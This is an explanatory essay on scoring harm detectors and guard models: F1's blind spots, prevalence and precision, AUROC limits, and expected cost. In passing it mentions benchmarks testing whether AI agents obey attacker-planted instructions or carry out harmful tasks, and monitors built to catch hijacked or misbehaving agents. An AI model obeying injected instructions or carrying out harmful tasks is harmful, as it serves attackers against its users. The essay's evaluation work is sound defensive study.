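# How to judge classifiers that detect harm: single scores, calibration, sample size and data quality

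## What does a harm detector decide, and how is it scored?

A harm detector is a classifier that labels each item "harmful" or "benign". The item may be a social media post, an image, a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer. Developers usually summarize a detector's performance with a single number, most often its accuracy or a measure called F1. How useful that number is depends on what the detector does with each item and what the evaluator counts.

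Harm detectors have four main uses. Social media platforms use them to filter out uploads that break the rules. Guard models screen the inputs or outputs of a language model. In *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), the guard intercepts a prompt before it reaches the model, and the system may then block the request or show a warning. Child-safety teams use detectors to find images of sexual abuse that nobody has catalogued yet. AI companies also use them to spot misuse of their own services. OpenAI, for example, monitors its products for attempts to sexualise children, partly with its own models.

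For abuse images, the classifier works alongside an older technique, hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known material. ROOST, which builds free safety tools for online platforms, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly made images, including those from generative AI, have no fingerprint on file. A classifier can still estimate how likely such an image is to show abuse. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) add that investigators also use these estimates to prioritise cases and identify victims. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to publish performance data because safety teams need it to decide how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and when a person should take over.

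### From item to score, and from score to decision

Most detectors first produce a score, then a verdict. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's free detector for developers, uses the example of a single frame from a war film. The model gives the frame a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. The frame scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags it for violence only. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence, but the scores are calibrated only if, for example, 86% of items that score 0.86 for violence are actually violent.

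*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes each step its guard for Bangla prompts takes to reach a decision. The classifier turns the prompt into numerical features, takes a weighted sum of them for each class, and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one. The score is the probability of the class "unsafe". If the score is 0.43 or higher, the guard refuses the prompt. If the score is lower and no class has a probability above 0.55, the guard sends the prompt to review. It allows all other prompts.

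The 0.43 is a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. The developers chose it on a separate set of prompts to balance the harm caught against false alarms on harmless requests. They also keep a lower threshold of 0.35 for catching more harm. A prompt that scores 0.40 for unsafe gets through at 0.43 but is refused at 0.35. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and some of the extra flags will land on harmful items and some on benign ones, so an error rate always applies to a detector at a particular threshold.

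The rule can use more than one cut-off. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a chatbot's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as the chatbot produces it. The guard stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The high cut-off is meant to catch short harmful replies, and the lower one answers that become harmful gradually. A rule that requires a long run of high scores can do well on a benchmark full of long harmful answers, but it cannot flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Lenin and colleagues note that the overall F1 does not reveal this failure, because such short answers are rare in most test sets.

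The application determines what happens after a flag. It may cut the answer off, replace the rest with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it to a person. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block, and warns that even a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. OpenAI also lets developers decide how, or whether, to use the conclusions of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reasons from a policy the developer writes. According to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), Google's classifier for abuse images assigns each image a priority for human review. The same wrong flag can therefore block a user's answer in one product but only take up a few moments of a reviewer's time in another.

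### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

To score a detector, an evaluator runs it on a test set in which every item already carries a reference label, "harmful" or "benign". Those labels can themselves be wrong or open to dispute, but the arithmetic takes them as the truth. "Harmful" is normally the positive class, as *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for Chinese, states outright. "Positive" is thus a term for a flag and has nothing to do with good news. Each item then falls into one of four groups:

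- a true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the detector flags;
- a false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flags;
- a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it lets through;
- a true negative (TN) is a benign item that it lets through.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 benign ones.

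| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (TP) | 198 (FP) | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 (FN) | 9,702 (TN) | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. All the usual measures are ratios of its cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 1% |
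| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 97.9% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items that it lets through | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | share of benign items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 31% |
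| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.46 |

Many papers call the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate" and the miss rate the "false-negative rate". Recall and the miss rate add up to one, so either can be calculated from the other.

The false-alarm rate of 2% and the precision of 31% both reflect the same 198 false alarms. Those 198 messages are a small share of the 9,900 benign messages but more than two-thirds of the 288 that a moderator has to review. Prevalence is low, with 99 benign messages for every harmful one, so even a 2% error rate on benign messages produces more false alarms than correct flags. Prevalence differs a good deal between collections. Chu and colleagues built their set of 18,134 Taiwanese prompts so that 7.18% were unsafe, which is about seven times the share in this example and close to what earlier research had found in real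 conversations with chatbots.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. When the two values are far apart, F1 is well below their ordinary average. For 90% and 31%, the average is about 0.61, but F1 is 0.46, much nearer to the lower value. A detector therefore needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

Accuracy is known to be misleading when harmful messages are rare. A detector that never flags anything is right about all 9,900 benign messages and wrong about all 100 harmful ones. Its accuracy is 99%, higher than the 97.9% of the detector that catches nine harmful messages in ten, but its recall and F1 are both zero. *CHILLGuard* cites this kind of imbalance as the reason to prefer F1 to accuracy. F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 9,702 benign messages that the second detector correctly left unflagged add nothing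 to its score.

That is an advantage, but F1 still does not describe the whole table. Opitz argues in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that a perfect measure cannot exist, because reducing a confusion matrix to one number necessarily loses information. A reader can calculate every ratio above from the four counts but cannot recover those counts from an F1 of 0.46.

Other measures do not depend on any one threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tests a guard named LLaDA-Guard, reports both F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To get the AUPRC, an evaluator moves the threshold through all its possible values, plots precision against recall at each, and measures the area under the curve. A high value means that the detector tends to score harmful items above benign ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for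 developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of the model's 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures help show which categories the model handles poorly, but they are less useful for picking a threshold, because a developer cannot tell from an AUPRC of 0.637 how many threats the model will miss at a given setting.

Nearly all such figures are point estimates, measured values without a range of uncertainty. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares guards on financial, medical and legal text and reports F1 for every guard on every benchmark. On prompts from the paper's own test set, its guard scores 93.3% and WildGuard, an earlier guard, scores 84.4%. A different sample of prompts from the same professions would have given somewhat different scores, and the size of the difference depends largely on the number of prompts in the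 sample. In the example of the 10,000 messages, the recall of 90% is based on only the 100 harmful ones.

### From error rates to risk

People who deploy a detector care about these measures because the two kinds of error do different harm. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that screen step-by-step reasoning models, explains that a high false-alarm rate means the guard blocks a lot of safe content and makes the product worse to use, while a high miss rate means unsafe content reaches users. In child-safety work, a miss may leave a victim undiscovered, and a false alarm takes up a trained reviewer's time.

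Risk, for a harm detector, is how often each kind of error happens in use, multiplied by the harm that the error does. Adding the two products gives the expected harm per item:

$$
\text{risk} = p \cdot m \cdot H_{\text{miss}} + (1 - p) \cdot a \cdot H_{\text{alarm}}
$$

In this formula, $p$ is the prevalence in real traffic, $m$ is the miss rate, $a$ is the false-alarm rate, and the two $H$ terms are the average harm of one miss and of one false alarm, in any common unit the operator can justify. In the example, the risk over 10,000 messages is 10 times the harm of a miss plus 198 times the harm of a false alarm. A service that handles a million messages a day with the same mix would have 1,000 misses and 19,800 false alarms daily.

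The same formula can also compare the detector with one that never flags anything, whose risk over 10,000 messages is 100 times the harm of a miss. The working detector prevents 90 of those misses but creates 198 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm (198 divided by 90). This condition is easy to meet for threats of violence that most people would want removed, at least if a false alarm only sends a message to review. It probably isn't met for mild rudeness if each flag triggers an automatic ban, even though accuracy, recall, precision and F1 are the same in both cases.

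Even this formula is a simplification, because it treats all misses as equally bad on average and counts a correct flag as harmless. A guard that checks an answer as it appears can flag it correctly but too late. Lenin and colleagues count it as a separate error when the guard flags unsafe text only after the user has seen it. They also count separately the case in which the guard cuts off an answer that looked dangerous at the start but would have stayed safe.

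A test can measure a detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold, on one collection of items, against one set of labels. The prevalence of harmful items has to be estimated from the traffic the detector will handle, and the harm of each error depends on what the application does with a flag and who is affected. A developer who publishes only an accuracy or F1 score combines even the two measured rates into one figure.

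## What do accuracy and F1 hide about the kind of error made?

Two detectors can have the same F1 but mostly make different kinds of error. Suppose an evaluator tests both on 500 harmful and 500 benign messages. The strict detector misses 50 harmful messages and wrongly flags 150 benign ones. The lenient detector misses 140 harmful messages but wrongly flags only 20 benign ones. F1 is 900/1,100 for the strict detector and 720/880 for the lenient one, both about 0.82.

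The strict detector blocks 30% of harmless messages and the lenient one only 4%, a difference that users of a chat service would soon notice. But the lenient detector lets through 28% of harmful messages, compared with 10% for the strict one.

The strict detector has an accuracy of 80% and the lenient one 84%, but only because the lenient detector makes fewer errors in total (160 against 200). A detector with 150 misses and 50 false alarms would have the same accuracy as the strict detector but three times as many misses. Researchers have long relied on this kind of count. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, cite a survey in which about 97% of the published results were error rates, which are one minus accuracy. They argue that for most problems one kind of error is worse than the other, so a measure that treats them as equal is wrong.

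Guard models in actual use can also have similar F1 scores but opposite faults. In *TRACE*, two of Meta's guards have nearly the same F1 on the reasoning that models write before they answer, 63.7% for LlamaGuard-2 and 63.1% for LlamaGuard-3-8B. LlamaGuard-2's false-alarm rate is much higher than its miss rate, while the reverse is true of LlamaGuard-3-8B. *TRACE* describes F1 as a reliable indicator of whether a guard's judgments are correct, but a developer who read only the F1 table would think the two guards interchangeable. The difference is clear in the benchmark's charts of the two error rates.

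### The score for flagging everything

F1 can also be high for a detector that does no detecting. If a detector flags every item, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, π, because the flagged items are simply the whole test set. The harmonic mean of the two is

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \pi \cdot 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}
$$

A classifier that flags every item as harmful gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful, 0.33 when 20% of items are harmful, and only 0.02 when 1% are. An F1 of 0.65 would therefore be impressive on a test set with few harmful items, but on a balanced one it is worse than flagging everything.

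In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a benchmark on which the kind of error matters. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent (a system that acts through software tools) could rely on a single safety score. They ran four benchmarks, with the official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, uses the model as a harm detector that reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The other three test how a model behaves as the agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm checks whether it carries out harmful tasks.

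R-Judge's headline measure is F1. Of its 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690. Twenty-one models gave enough valid answers to count, and five of them scored lower than that, between 0.30 and 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate, wrongly flagging only 3% of the safe records, but its F1 was 0.702, only 0.012 higher than always answering "unsafe". That difference is smaller than the typical standard error of an F1 score on this benchmark, about 0.018.

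The low F1 score for o3-mini, about 0.70, is partly deserved. The other figures that Wang and colleagues list imply that it caught only about 55% of the unsafe records, which would be a serious weakness in a guard. But o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 96% of the safe records and practically all of the unsafe ones, and its F1 also works out at about 0.70.

Wang and colleagues say that all five low-scoring models tell safe records from unsafe ones, but this is barely true of Claude 3 Haiku. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that it labels correctly, is 0.51, while the empty policy's is 0.50. The five models are now old, and newer ones may easily beat the empty policy. But the empty policy's score of 0.690 depends only on the mix of records in the test set, so it will remain the baseline as long as that mix stays the same.

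The choice of measure also affected the rest of the audit. Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.16. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore conclude that R-Judge mostly tracks general knowledge or that it hardly does.

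The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. An early comparison of seven models suggested a trade-off between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising safe records (a correlation of −0.64), but this disappeared when all 18 were included (+0.02). After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no link between the safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks, though with so few models they could have missed one. AgentHarm scores did correlate (0.72) with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some agreement was to be expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

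In *TRACE*, 46% of the reasoning traces are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every trace would have an F1 of about 63%. LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-3-8B score about the same, and six of the other 16 guards score lower.

### Why F1 behaves this way

F1 leaves out true negatives, so benign items affect it only when the detector wrongly flags them. The strict detector's 150 false alarms came from 500 benign messages. If they had come from 50,000, its false-alarm rate would have been 0.3% instead of 30%, but its F1 would still have been 0.82.

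Leaving out true negatives made sense for document search, where F1 began. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure back to a 1979 textbook by van Rijsbergen. A search engine correctly ignores a huge, often unknown number of irrelevant documents, and adding more of them to the collection shouldn't improve its score. The omission makes less sense for a chat service, where each true negative is a person who asked something harmless and got an answer.

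F1 also contains an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. False alarms and misses have the same weight in the denominator, so it may look as if F1 treats them equally. But each miss also takes a true positive out of the numerator, and so it lowers the score by more than a false alarm does. If $H$ is the number of harmful items in the test set, the formula can be rearranged to give the number of false alarms that goes with a given F1:

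$$
FP = \left(\frac{2}{F_1} - 1\right) TP - H
$$

Each additional harmful item that a detector catches therefore makes up for $2/F_1 - 1$ additional false alarms. At an F1 of 0.82, that is 1.44 false alarms per extra catch. The strict detector catches 90 more harmful messages than the lenient one and raises 130 more false alarms, which is also a ratio of 1.44, so the two tie on F1. The ratio is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and close to 1 near a perfect score. F1 therefore gives a miss less weight relative to a false alarm as detectors improve, although the people who deploy them did not choose that weighting.

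Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, make a related objection. They show that F1 is also a weighted average of recall and precision, in which the weight on recall is

$$
\frac{TP + FN}{2TP + FP + FN}
$$

This weight depends on the detector's own results: it is 45% for the strict detector and 57% for the lenient one. In both cases, whichever of precision and recall is lower gets the larger weight. Hand and Christen compare this to comparing two people's heights when one is measured in centimetres and the other in inches. They suggest adjusting the thresholds until every detector flags the same number of items, which makes the weights the same for all of them. I think their objection to F1 stands even though F1 can also be written as a harmonic mean, which treats precision and recall alike. However one writes the formula, the rate at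 which F1 trades precision against recall still changes from one detector to another.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and says that there is always something better than F1. His main example comes from software that labels parts of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and developers found that they could raise their F-scores by having the program call it a noun every time. This guess has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95, and a program built to find the verbs too could score lower. Powers also warns against averaging F-scores across data sets, because each score is relative to its own mix of real and predicted positives. He concedes that the problem is sometimes small, because precision, recall and F1 are all equal when a detector flags exactly as many items as are truly harmful.

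Hand and colleagues disagree with part of this. In their view, whether F1's omission of true negatives is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. That seems right for harm detectors. Analysts who review a queue of suspected abuse images mainly need to know what share of the queue is abuse (precision) and what share of all abuse images reaches the queue (recall). For a guard that blocks chatbot users' requests, the share of harmless requests it blocks also matters, and F1 doesn't measure that.

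### What the alternatives add and leave out

The table compares the strict and lenient detectors with the empty policy on the same 1,000 messages. Higher is better in every row except the last two.

| Measure | Strict (50 misses, 150 false alarms) | Lenient (140 misses, 20 false alarms) | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
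| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0 (by convention) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost, λ = 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

F-beta is the general form of F1. The evaluator chooses a number β, which van Rijsbergen meant as how many times more important recall is than precision:

$$
F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}
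$$

The strict detector scores higher when β is 2, and the lenient one scores higher when β is 0.5. To choose β, the evaluator at least has to state a preference. But F-beta still leaves out true negatives, and putting more weight on recall makes flagging everything look better. At β = 2, that policy scores 0.83 and beats the lenient detector. Christen and colleagues add that β doesn't fully determine the weights on precision and recall, because they still vary with each detector's results.

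The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is the ordinary correlation between the reference labels and the detector's verdicts, when both are written as zeros and ones:

$$
\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}
$$

According to *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020), MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Random guessing gives about zero. However, *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) points out that MCC treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. On the balanced test set, a detector with 150 misses and 50 false alarms has an MCC of 0.61, the same as the strict detector, which has 50 misses and 150 false alarms. Opitz also shows that MCC changes with prevalence and that an additional correct verdict can sometimes lower it.

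Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. It doesn't change with prevalence because each rate refers to only one class, and Opitz finds that it has all five properties he looks for in such a measure. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. But balanced accuracy too is the same for the strict detector and its mirror image, and it can be high when most flags are wrong. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 messages has a balanced accuracy of 0.94 but a precision of 31%.

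Expected cost makes the trade-off explicit:

$$
R = (1-\pi) \cdot FA + \pi \cdot \lambda \cdot \text{Miss}
$$

Here $FA$ is the false-alarm rate, $\text{Miss}$ is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. $R$ is the risk from the previous section divided by the harm of one false alarm, so it measures the average harm per item in units of one false alarm. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that the ordinary and balanced error rates are special cases of this kind of average, which it calls expected cost. Reporting accuracy amounts to setting λ to 1, and reporting balanced accuracy amounts to setting it to the number of benign items per harmful one, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%.

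The strict and lenient detectors both have an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced test set, but F1 doesn't show which one's errors do less total harm. That depends on prevalence and on λ, which is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. On the balanced set, the strict detector does less harm than the lenient one if λ is above 1.44, the same ratio implicit in their F1 scores. If λ is above 7, flagging everything does even less harm. At a prevalence of 1%, with the same error rates, the strict detector does less harm than the lenient one only if λ is at least 143.

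λ is hard to choose. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very hard to say how much worse one kind of misdiagnosis is than the other, and that it is hard even in finance, where both errors cost money. One solution is to use cost curves, which Petty (2025) explains in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*. They plot each classifier's expected cost against a combination of prevalence and error costs, next to the lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. An operator then needs only a rough idea of λ. For example, someone who is sure that a miss is between 2 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the strict detector on the balanced set.

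Even then, the total doesn't show how much of the cost comes from misses, or who bears it. The formula also assigns no cost to correct flags. Hand and colleagues describe a measure for card fraud that includes the cost of investigating every flagged transaction, even those that turn out to be fraud. Reviewers of harmful content also have to investigate every flag.

### How good is the case for a single number?

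There are good reasons to want a single score. Opitz, despite his criticism, accepts that people need one to rank classifiers and select among them. With several measures, one detector may win on some and lose on others. Hand and colleagues warn that the comparisons can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Software that automatically searches for the best settings also needs a single value to maximise. A measure agreed in advance stops developers from picking whichever one makes their own model look best.

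Common measures agree on which of two detectors ranks higher when one is better on both kinds of error. On R-Judge, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flags 14% of safe records and catches about 84% of unsafe ones, while GPT-4.1-nano wrongly flags 21% and catches about 39%. F1, balanced accuracy and expected cost all rank DeepSeek-V3 first, however λ weights the two errors. When one detector has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, the ranking depends on the measure. Hand and colleagues compared four classification methods on two data sets using ten measures, and found that the ranking could change radically from one measure to another.

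Model selection requires a single number, but it doesn't have to be F1. Christen and colleagues call F1 dangerous for automatic tuning because settings with very different outcomes can have the same score. Expected cost with a stated λ and prevalence works just as well, and a team building a guard for its own product is well placed to state both. This is harder for a developer who publishes a guard for thousands of other companies, because a children's game and a forum for crime novelists need different values of λ.

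F1 communicates a classifier's errors rather poorly. Precision and recall are each a probability that a reader can picture, but Christen and colleagues note that their harmonic mean isn't the probability of anything. "Misses 10% of harmful messages and blocks 30% of harmless ones" is easier to understand than "F1 of 0.82" and takes only one more number. If there is room for just one, a developer can report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of, say, 1%, so the reader can see what was held constant.

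Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall. Wang and colleagues ask for the full confusion matrix. Its four counts fit on one line and let readers apply their own value of λ.

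## Why can a detector with good test scores be mostly wrong when harm is rare?

In the example of 10,000 messages, 1% of which were harmful, the detector caught 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 2% of benign ones. Its precision was 31% and its F1 was 0.46. Suppose an evaluator now tests the same detector, at the same threshold, on 100 harmful and 100 benign messages. It catches 90 harmful messages, misses 10 and raises 2 false alarms, so its precision is 98% and its F1 is 180/192, or 0.94. Both scores are higher only because harmful messages make up half of this test instead of 1%.

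Many benchmarks, including R-Judge and *TRACE*, look more like the balanced test than like real traffic.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gets from recall, the probability of a flag given harm, to precision, the probability of harm given a flag. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Harmful messages are a share $p$ of the traffic and the detector flags a share $r$ of them, so correct flags make up $pr$ of all messages. By the same reasoning, false alarms make up $(1-p)a$. Precision is therefore

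$$
\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,a}
$$

For the example, that is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$
\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{a}
$$

The first fraction on the right depends only on the traffic, and the second on the detector's two rates. Here $r/a$ is 45, so a flag makes the odds that a message is harmful 45 times higher. That is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, they rise to only about 1 to 222.

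| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct flag | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 31% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 222 | 0.01 |

As a rule of thumb, most flags are right only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09%, about 22 times lower than its actual rate. Even if it caught every harmful message, its precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

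*TRACE* describes the error rates of one guard, PolyGuard-8B, as low. The guard misses 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 9.11% of safe ones. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, only about 9% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe.

Prevalence can also change which of two detectors is better. *TWGuard* compares two versions of its guard, one trained on data with the natural share of unsafe prompts and the other on a balanced set. Their F1 scores are almost the same, 0.965 and 0.962, on a test in which 20% of prompts are unsafe. At a prevalence of 1%, however, the version trained on natural data would have a precision of about 83% and the other about 51%. These estimates are uncertain because the first version raised only one false alarm in the test and the second only five. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a larger gap for detectors of AI-generated images. An ensemble did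 better on the benchmark than a single detector, but its false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. At a prevalence of 1%, which is plausible for a general stream of images according to the paper, precision would be 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble.

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test can still be wrong about most of what it flags in real use. In 2025 Anthropic reported preliminary results for a classifier that looks for queries about nuclear weapons. On synthetic conversations, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, whereas Anthropic says such conversations are rare in real use. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful and the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the flags would be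 correct. The test can rule out a rate of 0.1% only if it included enough benign conversations, as a later section explains.

### Do the two rates carry over to real traffic?

Bayes' rule is exact, but its predictions are only as accurate as the rates put into it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests the rule on a detector unrelated to harm, using three pools of economic data. In two of the pools, at least 82% of items were positives, and the detector's average precision was 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of items were positives, and precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the third pool, but the calculation used the recall measured in that same pool, which an operator who has not yet labelled any live traffic would not have.

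The false-alarm rate can change too, because some benign items are much easier than others to mistake for harmful ones. A guard that never flags recipes may often flag questions about medication. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that check whether an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. It finds that their precision depends as much on the mix of benign runs as on how common attacks are.

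Some developers now address prevalence explicitly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI agents, uses the formula above to report precision at a stated prevalence, alongside the miss rate. The model card for OpenAI's abuse-image classifier (OpenAI, 2026) includes a section on understanding precision in live use.

### What the area under a curve leaves out

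All the figures so far are for one threshold. Researchers often compare detectors across every possible threshold, using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the evaluator lowers the threshold. It starts at zero on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everything. Random scores give a diagonal line between these points.

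The area under this curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate the two classes perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026), a paper on hospital alerts, writes it as a count over pairs:

$$
\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in Q} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]
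$$

Here $P$ is the set of harmful items, $Q$ is the set of benign ones and $s$ is the score. The term in bold is 1 if the harmful item has the higher score and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair contains one item from each class, so prevalence has no effect on the result. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing results from different test sets, but a detector with a high AUROC can have almost any precision.

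AUROC is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A large service that looks for rare harm may have to keep its false-alarm rate below 1%, but those rates get only one hundredth of the weight in this average. Half of the weight goes to rates above 50%, and nobody would run a guard that blocks most harmless requests.

Suppose a detector gives 1% of benign messages higher scores than any harmful message, and gives the rest lower scores than any harmful message. Its AUROC is 0.99. In a million messages, if 0.1% are harmful, a moderator who started with the highest scores would have to read 9,990 benign messages before reaching the first harmful one.

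Real detectors have a milder form of this problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that check AI agents by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One monitor that combined activations with the agent's observable behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of target cases when its threshold was set to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. The test plan required at least 80% at both limits. The monitor still did better than one without access to activations, so its AUROC reflected a real improvement, but one too small for the planned use.

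One detector in the hijacking paper has an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is only 7.6% when attacks occur in 2% of runs and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them. That is about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks occurred in 0.1% of runs, its precision would be 0.4%. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, has a precision of 24% at the 2% attack rate, but it catches only 68% of attacks, not the intended 80%.

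The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does change with prevalence. A detector that scores items at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but very good when 1% of items are harmful. The hijacking detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has an AUPRC of 0.232 at an attack rate of 2%, where chance would give 0.02. An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence of the test set, and one measured on a balanced set is almost no guide to how well a detector finds rare harm.

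The area under the precision-recall curve is also an average, taken over levels of recall. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) concerns software for spotting early abnormal tissue in the oesophagus. It cites an analysis by McDermott and colleagues, which found that neither this area nor the area under the ROC curve is always preferable when positives are rare. The paper adds that neither area reflects the burden of false alarms on the people who use the system.

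For harm detectors, averaging performance over the false-alarm rates that operators would actually use makes more sense than using AUROC, which averages over all rates. The reasonable defence of AUROC is that a developer often doesn't know what threshold users will choose. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) considers this argument for a hospital network whose wards can act on different numbers of alerts, and shows that the algorithm with the highest AUROC may not do the most good. The argument is weaker still for harm detectors, because one operator may accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and another 5%, but hardly any would accept 50%.

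### Recall at a low false-alarm rate

In 2025 a researcher in differential privacy, the mathematics of protecting personal data, proposed a different standard for classifiers that detect misaligned AI. Developers would report recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and draw the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. An ordinary plot squeezes all false-alarm rates below 1% into the first hundredth of the horizontal axis, while a logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 1% to 10%.

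The idea came from research on privacy attacks, where two attacks can have the same AUROC even though only one is dangerous. The dangerous attack reliably extracts a secret from one person in a thousand and does no better than chance on everyone else, while the other does slightly better than chance on everyone.

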